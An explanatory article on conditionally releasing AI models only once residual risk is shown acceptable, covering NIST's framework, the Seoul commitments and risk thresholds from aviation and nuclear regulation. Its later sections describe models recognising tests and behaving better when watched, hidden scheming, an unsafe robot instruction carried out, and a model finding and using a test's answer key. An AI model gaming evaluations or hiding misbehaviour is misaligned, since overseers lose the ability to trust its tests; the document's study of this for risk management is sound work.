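# Suspending the release of AI models until their remaining risk is shown to be acceptable

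## What the rule says and where it came from

Conditional release is the rule that a developer may release an AI model to people outside the company only after showing that its remaining risk is acceptable. A model that fails this test stays in-house, or is withdrawn if already released, until better safeguards reduce the risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, included a version of this rule in its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, says that where an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", the organisation should halt its development and deployment "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST's three examples are significant harm that is about to happen, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk.

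NIST reached that wording in steps. The initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), released that March, treated unacceptable risk as a reason to ask "whether an AI system should be designed, developed, or deployed at all", which is close to a ban. The second draft, in August, called for a stop in some cases of "the highest risk", but only until developers had "sufficiently mitigated" it. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) quoted that sentence with approval. For the final text, NIST changed "highest" to "unacceptable" and "mitigated" to "managed". The first change is an improvement, since some system always carries the highest risk, whether or not that risk is serious. The second is more doubtful, because the framework's Core, a list of recommended outcomes, names four ways to respond to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid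 it or accept it (NIST, 2023). Read literally, the final text would let a company end a stop by deciding to accept the risk. NIST probably did not mean that, but the sentence does not rule it out.

The sentence is also not binding. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary, and the second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (August 2022), had already stated that the framework "is not a compliance mechanism". NIST also declined to set a figure for how much risk is too much. Where no established guideline exists, it told organisations to define a reasonable risk tolerance themselves, meaning their readiness to bear risk in pursuit of their objectives. Two developers with identical models and test results could therefore make opposite decisions and both be following the advice. NIST is now revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July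 2025 told it to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change; the stop sentence is not on that list.

### Risk, safeguards and what remains

Suppose a landlord rents out a cabin with a wood stove that can leak carbon monoxide. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Here, the risk might be a 1 in 1,000 chance each winter that a leak kills a guest. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. If the landlord fits an alarm that wakes people in time in 95 cases out of 100, the chance of a death falls to 1 in 20,000. The risk that remains is the residual risk. The acceptance criterion is the test that somebody (the landlord, an insurer, the local council) applies to the residual risk to decide whether guests may stay.

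With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the cabin fails. The landlord then pays for a yearly chimney sweep, which cuts leaks to a tenth and lowers the estimate to 1 in 200,000, so the cabin passes. The arithmetic holds only if the alarm is no more likely to fail when the chimney is blocked than at any other time. A landlord who forgets the sweep may well forget the batteries too, in which case the true risk is higher than the estimate.

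A numerical limit of this kind is called a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists other criteria used in older industries: the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the operator uses the best available technology, or the people exposed have consented. The choice of criterion can change whether a risk is judged acceptable. For example, a landlord who had bought the best alarm on the market might meet the technology criterion with a risk of 1 in 20,000 but still exceed the numerical limit.

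NIST's definitions of residual risk also differ slightly. *Framing Risk* uses a standard definition, the risk remaining after treatment. The Core defines negative residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which, read narrowly, could include only untreated hazards and leave out the risk that remains from treated ones. The broader definition is the useful one for a rule about release. An AI developer's safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft. All of these can sometimes fail, and the total should include the risk from those failures.

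### The loop

The cabin owner followed a process that Koessler and colleagues describe as common practice in other industries. Before a high-stakes decision, a company compares its risk estimate with a limit set in advance. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and repeats the process. For an AI model, the process works as follows.

1. The developer identifies the ways in which the model could lead to serious harm, for instance by helping someone acquire a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.
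2. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, with the existing safeguards in place.
3. It compares the estimate with the acceptance criterion.
4. If the estimate is too high, it adds or strengthens safeguards.
5. It estimates again, because the first figure described a differently protected model.
6. It releases the model if the new estimate meets the criterion. Otherwise it holds the model back and returns to the fourth step.

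Koessler and colleagues illustrate the result of the second step with a hypothetical company whose release raises by 0.01% the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. They point out that any company that releases a model accepts some such figure, whether or not it has calculated one. In practice, developers have mostly compared the model's abilities, which are easier to measure than risk, with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability beyond which they require extra safeguards.

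NIST distributed the same steps over three of the framework's four functions. Mapping the context and risks should tell an organisation enough for a first "go/no-go" decision, measuring supplies the estimates, and managing includes deciding whether development or deployment should proceed. The fourth function, governing, covers the policies and responsibilities for this work. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, advises organisations to keep monitoring systems after release and to decommission those that exceed their risk tolerance.

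The loop can stall in two places. If a developer runs out of safeguards to add, the hold continues. The loop can also fail at the start, if nobody can say with any confidence what the risks are. For that case, NIST's *Map*, another Playbook chapter, advises that an organisation may consider a "no-go" if mapping the risk is "prohibitively difficult", though this wording also leaves it free to go ahead.

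### Five choices that make it a working rule

Turning NIST's sentence into a rule that a developer could follow or break requires answering five questions: what triggers a stop, what level of risk is acceptable, who must prove that the risk is acceptable, who decides, and what ends the stop. The framework and its Playbook contain partial answers to all five.

Two of NIST's three example triggers, imminent harm and harm already under way, fit a system in use better than one awaiting release. The third, catastrophic risk, most clearly covers a finished model that nobody outside the developer has used. The Playbook gives a longer list of reasons to take a system out of service, including risks above the tolerance threshold, safeguards beyond the organisation's capacity, and an impending risk that nobody can fix in time. The last of these would allow a stop based on a forecast, before any harm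 occurs.

Each organisation chooses its own acceptable level of risk, but NIST advises it to identify a maximum above which it will not deploy the system, or will retire it early. It helps to set this maximum before the results come in. Koessler and colleagues say that one advantage of risk thresholds is that they guard against motivated reasoning, where a company with a finished product persuades itself that whatever risk the product carries is tolerable.

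The framework contains two answers to the question of who must prove what. The stop sentence applies when a system "presents" unacceptable risk, which a developer could take to mean that it may continue until somebody demonstrates the danger. In the Core, however, NIST asks that "the AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe" and that its residual risk not exceed the tolerance, which leaves the developer to do the demonstrating. The two readings agree about a model with well-understood risks, but if nobody has managed to measure the risks, the first allows release while the second requires the developer to wait. During drafting, the UC Berkeley group objected that the second draft's phrase, "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe", might suggest that testing could follow deployment, and proposed "the product to be deployed" instead. The final text has nearly those words.

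NIST gives responsibility for the decision to the organisation's executive leadership. It also advises, in the Playbook, that go/no-go decisions "remain independent from stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests". The two seem hard to reconcile in a company whose executives answer for its revenue, unless someone else has a say.

The framework says only that the stop lasts until risks can be "sufficiently managed", but NIST gives more detail in the Playbook. It suggests that an organisation investigate the root cause of a deactivation, set criteria for redeploying the updated components, and permanently retire any that cannot meet them. It also warns that removing a system, even temporarily, can cause disruption downstream, and recommends backup systems. Limiting that disruption is presumably part of what "in a safe manner" means.

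### The Seoul commitments

Some AI companies had stopping conditions before the Seoul summit of May 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all three included conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient. The UK government had also collected similar ideas in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a 2023 paper that it offered companies as a reference point and explicitly not as mandatory policy.

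On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a common set of promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government says more organisations had joined by February 2025.

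The text, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), follows the loop closely. Each company undertook to assess the risks of its most capable models, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it had arrived at the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and set out processes for going ahead only if it assessed that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below them. They were to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

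This trigger improves on the one in NIST's sentence because outsiders can hold a company to a threshold it has published, and the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. The default is also firmer, since a company goes ahead only if it finds that the residual risk is low enough. But the company makes that finding itself. It also chooses the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may define it by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. It may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. A company could therefore keep all these promises without ever holding back a model if it set its threshold high enough.

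The text has no separate provision for ending a stop. In a comment that accompanied the announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described the companies as having promised to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe". That is the natural reading of the text, although the word "until" is his. He added that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, who had signed the Berkeley comments to NIST two years earlier and was by then safety adviser to xAI, also saw the commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation.

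Governments took on a smaller task. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). In the passage that Koessler and colleagues quote, the ministers spoke of identifying the level at which risk would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". A developer can use such a threshold to determine when it needs safeguards, but it also needs a limit on residual risk to determine when those safeguards are good enough for release.

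NIST also moved towards explicit thresholds in 2024. Its guidance on generative AI, as reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework (a catalogue of security controls), recommends minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria as part of the "go/no-go" approval of a deployment.

### Bans, pauses, liability and disclosure

People often discuss conditional release alongside four other policies, and the cabin example helps distinguish them. A permanent ban would forbid wood stoves in rented cabins even if the landlord swept the chimney every week, whereas under conditional release, new evidence or a new safeguard reopens the question. The difference is clearer in principle than in practice, because if no safeguard ever proves adequate, a suspension lasts as long as a ban would. The developer's only advantage is then that it may keep trying.

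A general pause would apply to every model, including those that pose little risk. Conditional release applies to each model separately, so one developer's failure to meet the condition does not by itself stop other developers, or stop the same developer from releasing a safer model. The distinction is less clear during development, because NIST's sentence and the Seoul promise both cover development as well as deployment. Applied strictly, they could halt work on a model before it is finished, though the reason would still be that model's own risk.

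Under a liability rule, a developer can release a model but must pay if it kills someone. This may well encourage care beforehand, and nobody has to agree on a risk estimate in advance. But the developer still decides whether to release the model, and compensation is of limited use when the harm is irreversible or larger than the developer could ever pay for, as a catastrophe would be.

Separately from its sentence about stopping, NIST's framework recommends that organisations document residual risks for those who acquire or use an AI system. This recommendation only calls for disclosure, so a developer could follow it fully and still release a model whose documented risk was enormous. The Seoul signatories promised disclosure in addition to their condition on release. They made an exception for details that would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree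 disproportionate to the benefit to society, but agreed to share even those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

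## How an acceptable level of risk is set

The cabin owner's limit of 1 in 100,000 was invented. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have to justify their limits, and they do so with a mixture of accident statistics, rough assumptions and arguments made at public inquiries.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets lower probability limits for failures with worse effects. The strictest limit applies to failures that would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft. The maker of an airliner should show that each such failure has an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Koessler and colleagues took this figure from FAA guidance of 1988. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) replaced that guidance in August 2024 and keeps the figure, though a calculated result up to three times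 higher can still count as "on the order of" it.

In an appendix, the FAA traces the figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British aviation regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause no more than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. In this account, the regulators started from the existing accident rate and did not ask passengers what risk they would accept. The FAA has kept the result because it considers the safety achieved since then acceptable.

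The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, per hour of flight. If an aircraft type had 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, and the fleet flew 10 million hours a year, it would average one catastrophe a year.

A manufacturer can meet the number and still fall short. Generally, no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The manufacturer also falls short if experience indicates that the failure can happen despite its calculation.

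### Two lines and a duty to do better

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two thresholds instead of one. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, revised 2020) sets them for a member of the public's yearly risk of dying from an accident at the site. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues give these numbers "per plant-year", but ONR's unit is one person's yearly risk from all possible accidents at a whole site, which may contain several facilities. ONR calculates that a single facility that only just met the related limits on radiation doses would expose a neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year.

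The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has separate thresholds for accidents that kill 100 people or more, set at 1 in 100,000 a year and 1 in 10 million a year. It counts deaths in the UK within a century of the accident, because most victims of a large radioactive release would die of its effects much later.

When the risk falls between the lines, the operator must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British law has imposed this duty on employers since 1974. According to a 1992 document that ONR still hosts, an operator may stop only when the cost of a further measure, "in money, time or trouble", is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. Suppose a new valve costs £1 million and would prevent harm that the operator values at £900,000. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to fit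 it, because the cost only slightly exceeds the benefit.

Neither line is a strict cutoff. The legal duty does not end at the lower one. In the 2014 edition, ONR allows its inspectors to stop asking for improvements there but does not give the operator "the option of stopping at this level". ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, would let an existing plant keep operating above the upper line if its operator shows that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant or restricting its operations.

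ONR also warns its inspectors about operators who refine a calculation until it just meets a target. It points out that moving an estimate slightly across the target "does not make an unsafe situation safe, or a safe one unsafe". When a case only just passes, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate.

The British lines have a more public origin than the aviation figure. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and the Health and Safety Executive (1988) did so. The line for accidents with 100 or more deaths draws on a later inquiry, into Hinkley Point C. ONR says its accident targets have no legal force and come from arguments at such inquiries and from government policy statements.

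### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues reviewed such limits in several industries to see what AI developers and regulators could adopt. They distinguished risk thresholds from two substitutes that are easier to measure.

Compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to measure. A developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to select models that need closer examination.

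Capability thresholds are more closely tied to risk, since a model that cannot help with a weapon adds little to the risk from that weapon. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared, and developers tended to leave these factors out. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold stricter than the risk warrants.

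A risk threshold might require that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. A developer can apply this limit directly as the acceptance criterion in the loop. Exceeding the limit might require the developer to notify its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto, or to run further tests with outside evaluators, rather than automatically blocking release.

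When the limit is used indirectly, the developer or a regulator works out in advance which capabilities would push the risk over it and which safeguards would bring the risk back under. At release, the developer only has to test for those capabilities and check the safeguards. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to decide whether plants in general need new protective measures.

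The main argument for risk thresholds is that they apply to the harm itself, so a developer cannot satisfy them by controlling a capability that turns out to be harmless. They also make different dangers comparable. If capability thresholds for hacking and biology correspond to very different numbers of expected deaths, the developer is spending its safety budget badly, and it will not notice unless it converts both into the same unit. Without a fixed limit, a company might also commission a risk estimate and then ignore it. Finally, a regulator that sets only the limit leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, but it needs enough expertise to check each company's estimate, and perhaps to produce its own.

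The strongest objection to a limit on risk is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, for reasons covered in the next section. Koessler and colleagues discuss three others. The first is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have far more consequences than any developer could foresee or fairly answer for. They reply that a regulator can specify which harms count, and might begin with single events that cause large-scale harm and involve no other company that could be held responsible. The second is that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To make this harder, a developer could ask different assessors to estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it and releasing it, so that no one assessor controls the final number. The third is that people will not agree on how much risk is acceptable, but developers already assume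 some answer whenever they release a model.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds "inform" decisions but not "determine" them, at least until risk estimates improve. In their view, companies should use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, then rely mostly on the capability thresholds. A company might leave a capability threshold unchanged even if it estimates that the threshold allows too much risk, because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability is very useful.

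This advice is sensible when the numbers are unreliable, but it weakens one of the best arguments for having them. If a company may set aside the limit for good reasons, the motivated reasoning that the limit was supposed to prevent can affect its judgment of which reasons are good. The FAA and ONR also consider more than their numbers, but the other requirements in aviation, such as the ban on catastrophic single failures, mostly make the test harder to pass. ONR's duty to keep reducing risk also makes the test harder, though its allowance for existing plants makes it easier. Koessler and colleagues expect an AI company to weigh business risks and the likelihood that a competitor will soon release a similar model, and that likelihood will often favour release.

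### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The indirect method is easier to judge with numbers in it. All of those below are invented.

Suppose a government decides that the release of one AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The limit applies only to added risk because some risk of an attack would exist anyway. The government's risk model, which describes how the harm could happen, assumes that 20 groups seriously attempt such an attack each year and would use the AI model if it helped them. Without the AI model, each group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, so the yearly probability that one of them succeeds is about 20 in 100,000, or 2 in 10,000.

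If the AI model multiplies each group's chance by m, the risk it adds is

2 in 10,000 × (m − 1).

This stays within the limit of 1 in 10,000 as long as m is no more than 1.5, which means the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by up to half.

A developer can't measure m directly, since that would require real attacks, but it can ask untrained people to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles the hardest step. Suppose that 10% of them succeed using only the internet. If an attacker's overall chance of success rises in proportion to success at this step, which is a large assumption, then m = 1.5 puts the capability threshold at a 15% success rate. If 12% succeed with the model's help, the developer needs no extra safeguards against this risk.

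Suppose a new model raises them to 30%. Then m is 3, and the model would add a risk of 4 in 10,000 a year, four times the limit. The developer cannot release it until safeguards remove at least three quarters of the added risk, for instance by denying the model's help to 15 of the 20 groups.

The threshold depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. With 200 groups instead of 20, it falls from 15% to 10.5%, and a trial would need tens of thousands of participants to distinguish that reliably from 10%. With only two groups, the threshold rises to 60%. Koessler and colleagues note that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about malicious actors. A developer working alone would have to guess the number of groups, and in this example that guess matters more than anything the developer could measure in its own laboratory.

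The threshold also depends on which risks the limit has to cover. If the government meant its limit of 1 in 10,000 to cover cyberattacks as well, and split it equally between the two risks, the biological threshold would be 12.5%. The US space industry, which faced a similar problem, used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gases and blast from rocket launches, each of 30 in a million. As Koessler and colleagues describe, it later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total.

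### Judgements that no measurement settles

Better data would narrow the estimated number of attackers in the example, but the government would still have to choose whether to start from 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have mostly set such starting points by looking at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving, by copying another industry or, less often, by systematically analysing costs and benefits.

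The risks people already accept are a better guide to an acceptable level of risk for some hazards than for others. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, but the victims of an attack planned with an AI model may never have used one.

Copying existing limits has produced some agreement about risks to individuals, where many regulators use a figure of 1 in a million a year, but almost none about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI regulator could therefore set almost any limit it liked by choosing which existing one to copy.

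Cost-benefit analysis requires someone to decide how to measure benefits. Shipping regulators used airlines' revenue to measure aviation's economic benefit, calculated the benefit per death, and applied the same ratio to ships. Measuring AI's benefits by revenue would leave out much of what supporters of release care about, because a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than a developer earns from it. However benefits are measured, they should be counted when the limit is set, because the limit loses most of its effect if a company can raise them again after a model has failed the test.

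A regulator could set a looser limit where safeguards are expensive, or it could follow the British nuclear model, in which cost doesn't affect the upper limit but determines how much more the operator must do below it. For AI, the British model would sometimes be stricter than a single limit, because a model that met the upper limit might still have to wait if a cheap filter would make it safer. Critics of the British requirement to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) call it vague and say that it encourages excessive caution. The British government seems to share some of these concerns. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) announced nine principles on how to apply ALARP. *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed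 Smith, reports that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

When the risk is uncertain, a government may clear a model whose risk is unacceptable (a false pass) or hold back one whose risk is acceptable (a false block). If the government in the example knew only that there were between 2 and 200 groups, it could set the capability threshold anywhere from 10.5% to 60%. A lower threshold makes false passes less likely but false blocks more likely. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, which favors a threshold near the low end for an attack with 1,000 deaths. How low to set it depends on how much the government thinks people lose when it blocks a useful model.

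How a regulator treats extreme harms can make an even larger difference. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, whereas a regulator concerned only with the expected number of deaths would make it ten times stricter. For 100 deaths, the Dutch limit is as strict as the lower of ONR's two lines and a hundred times stricter than the upper one, although the two regulators may not count deaths in the same way.

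Extended to an AI catastrophe with a million deaths, the Dutch formula would set a limit of 1 in 1,000 trillion per year. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low, so the formula would in practice ban any model that might conceivably cause such a catastrophe. The Dutch regulator did not design it for this. Still, anyone who thinks society should be especially averse to very large disasters has to say at what point that aversion stops growing.

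### Who may decide

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and better incentives. A company that releases a model collects the revenue, while most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. Koessler and colleagues would have companies set thresholds only as a fallback, which is roughly the situation of the Seoul signatories.

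But a public body does not have to do all the work. In the example, the tolerated probability of 1 in 10,000 is a political choice. The number of groups is a matter for intelligence agencies, and developers and outside evaluators can test the model's effect on novices. A government could set the tolerated probability and leave most of the rest to people who know more about it, provided that it could check their work.

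Recent events in Britain suggest that it also matters which public body sets the standard. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, "not individual regulators", define the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026, ministers told UK Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets the existing framework. The panel was due to report by June, according to Reed Smith, but ONR (2026) was still waiting for the findings when it opened a consultation on its new principles on 27 July.

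An elected government arguably has a better claim than a regulator to decide what risks the public should bear. But the review made its recommendation to correct what it called an overly conservative culture, evidently expecting ministers to be less cautious than inspectors. Limits set by ministers may therefore be more legitimate but also looser. In the same consultation, ONR kept its thresholds for accidental deaths but proposed that its inspectors stop seeking improvements once a neighbour's yearly radiation dose is below 0.1 millisieverts, five times the existing threshold of 0.02.

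AI researchers have continued to borrow from these industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) names two proposals from 2025 that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation: an integrated risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and methods for identifying and analysing risks by Wisakanto and colleagues. But the paper, a catalogue of unsolved problems, still gives separate sections to setting risk criteria and to determining whether a risk is acceptable.

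Finding out what risk the public would accept is also hard, even in the nuclear industry, which has decades of experience with public consultation. US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in 1983. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave anyone with an interest in nuclear safety eight weeks to comment. The consultation form's 31 questions included whether the risk framework was suitable and whether ONR had described it clearly, but none asked what yearly chance of death people would accept.

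## How residual risk is estimated, and how far it can be

A limit on residual risk is of little use unless someone can tell whether a model meets it, and one of the main objections to conditional release is that nobody can. In the example above, the government tolerated an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer cannot measure a risk that small directly, because that would mean releasing the model thousands of times under the same conditions and counting the attacks. Records of past harm help little. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI, whereas the regulators of Concorde could start from an accident rate.

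Developers estimate residual risk by testing what the model can do, paying people to attack its safeguards, and sometimes running trials to measure how much it helps a human user. Researchers have begun to combine such results in quantitative risk models. The same evidence can support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### What the model can do

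On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. The network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls, and according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research division (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

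GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

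Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. A developer could no longer justify releasing such a model by arguing that it lacks the ability. But the result is of little use for estimating residual risk, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

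The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. Zorz reports that nobody was defending it, AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and a setup error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the test may have understated the danger in other respects, since a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the input required for the government's formula.

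A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than its success. Ziosi and colleagues warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded at least half of them as failures. AISI used that limit for most runs of three older models in its April 2026 tests on an easier network, giving each model 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million.

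Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that easier network, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck could explain that difference, but the newer version also completed a simulated industrial control system test that no earlier model had completed. A developer that tests one version and releases a later one may be relying on a result that doesn't apply to the released version.

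Commercial schedules make this worse, because realistic tests are slow and expensive. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 well before publishing its safety documentation. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had run the tests before the release.

### Models that recognise tests

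Even a long and well-funded test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The study measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they consider this unprompted.

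There is some evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity. Anthropic found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in about 26% of problems from a coding test and 16% of those from a test of destructive behaviour, but found such signs in under 1% of real conversations.

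Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a test can understate risk. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it schemes against its users in no more than 10% of cases, and a test finds 5%. If other evidence indicates that the model schemes 20 percentage points more often when it is not in a test, the real rate is 25%, and the developer has cleared a model that should have failed. Repeating the test would only measure the 5% more precisely. The developer has to compare the model's behaviour in conditions that resemble a test with its behaviour in conditions that resemble ordinary use.

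It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed a model's reasoning about being in a test, its covert misbehaviour increased. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" response might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

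The problem is most serious for tests of whether a model will misbehave on its own initiative, since a model might behave well during the test to hide that tendency. A model could also hide an ability. The problem is unlikely to explain a success like the one on Zero Energy, though a model can sometimes succeed by cheating. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

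### Whether the safeguards hold

If a model has a dangerous ability, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards. Suppose a developer draws n harmful requests at random from those that users would really send, and the safeguards stop them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

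(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. By the same calculation, thirty years without a biological attack of the relevant kind would only show that the yearly rate is below about 10%, which is a thousand times the government's limit.

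A developer can automate 30,000 requests, but it is harder to make the trials independent and similar to what the safeguards will face, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose the safeguards fail for one in a million possible requests. A random sample of 30,000 would have a 97% chance of finding none of these failures. But an attacker learns from each refusal, searches where a weakness seems likely, and can reuse or share any weakness they find. For attackers who know the weakness, the failure rate may then be close to 100%, even though the developer's estimate for random requests was correct.

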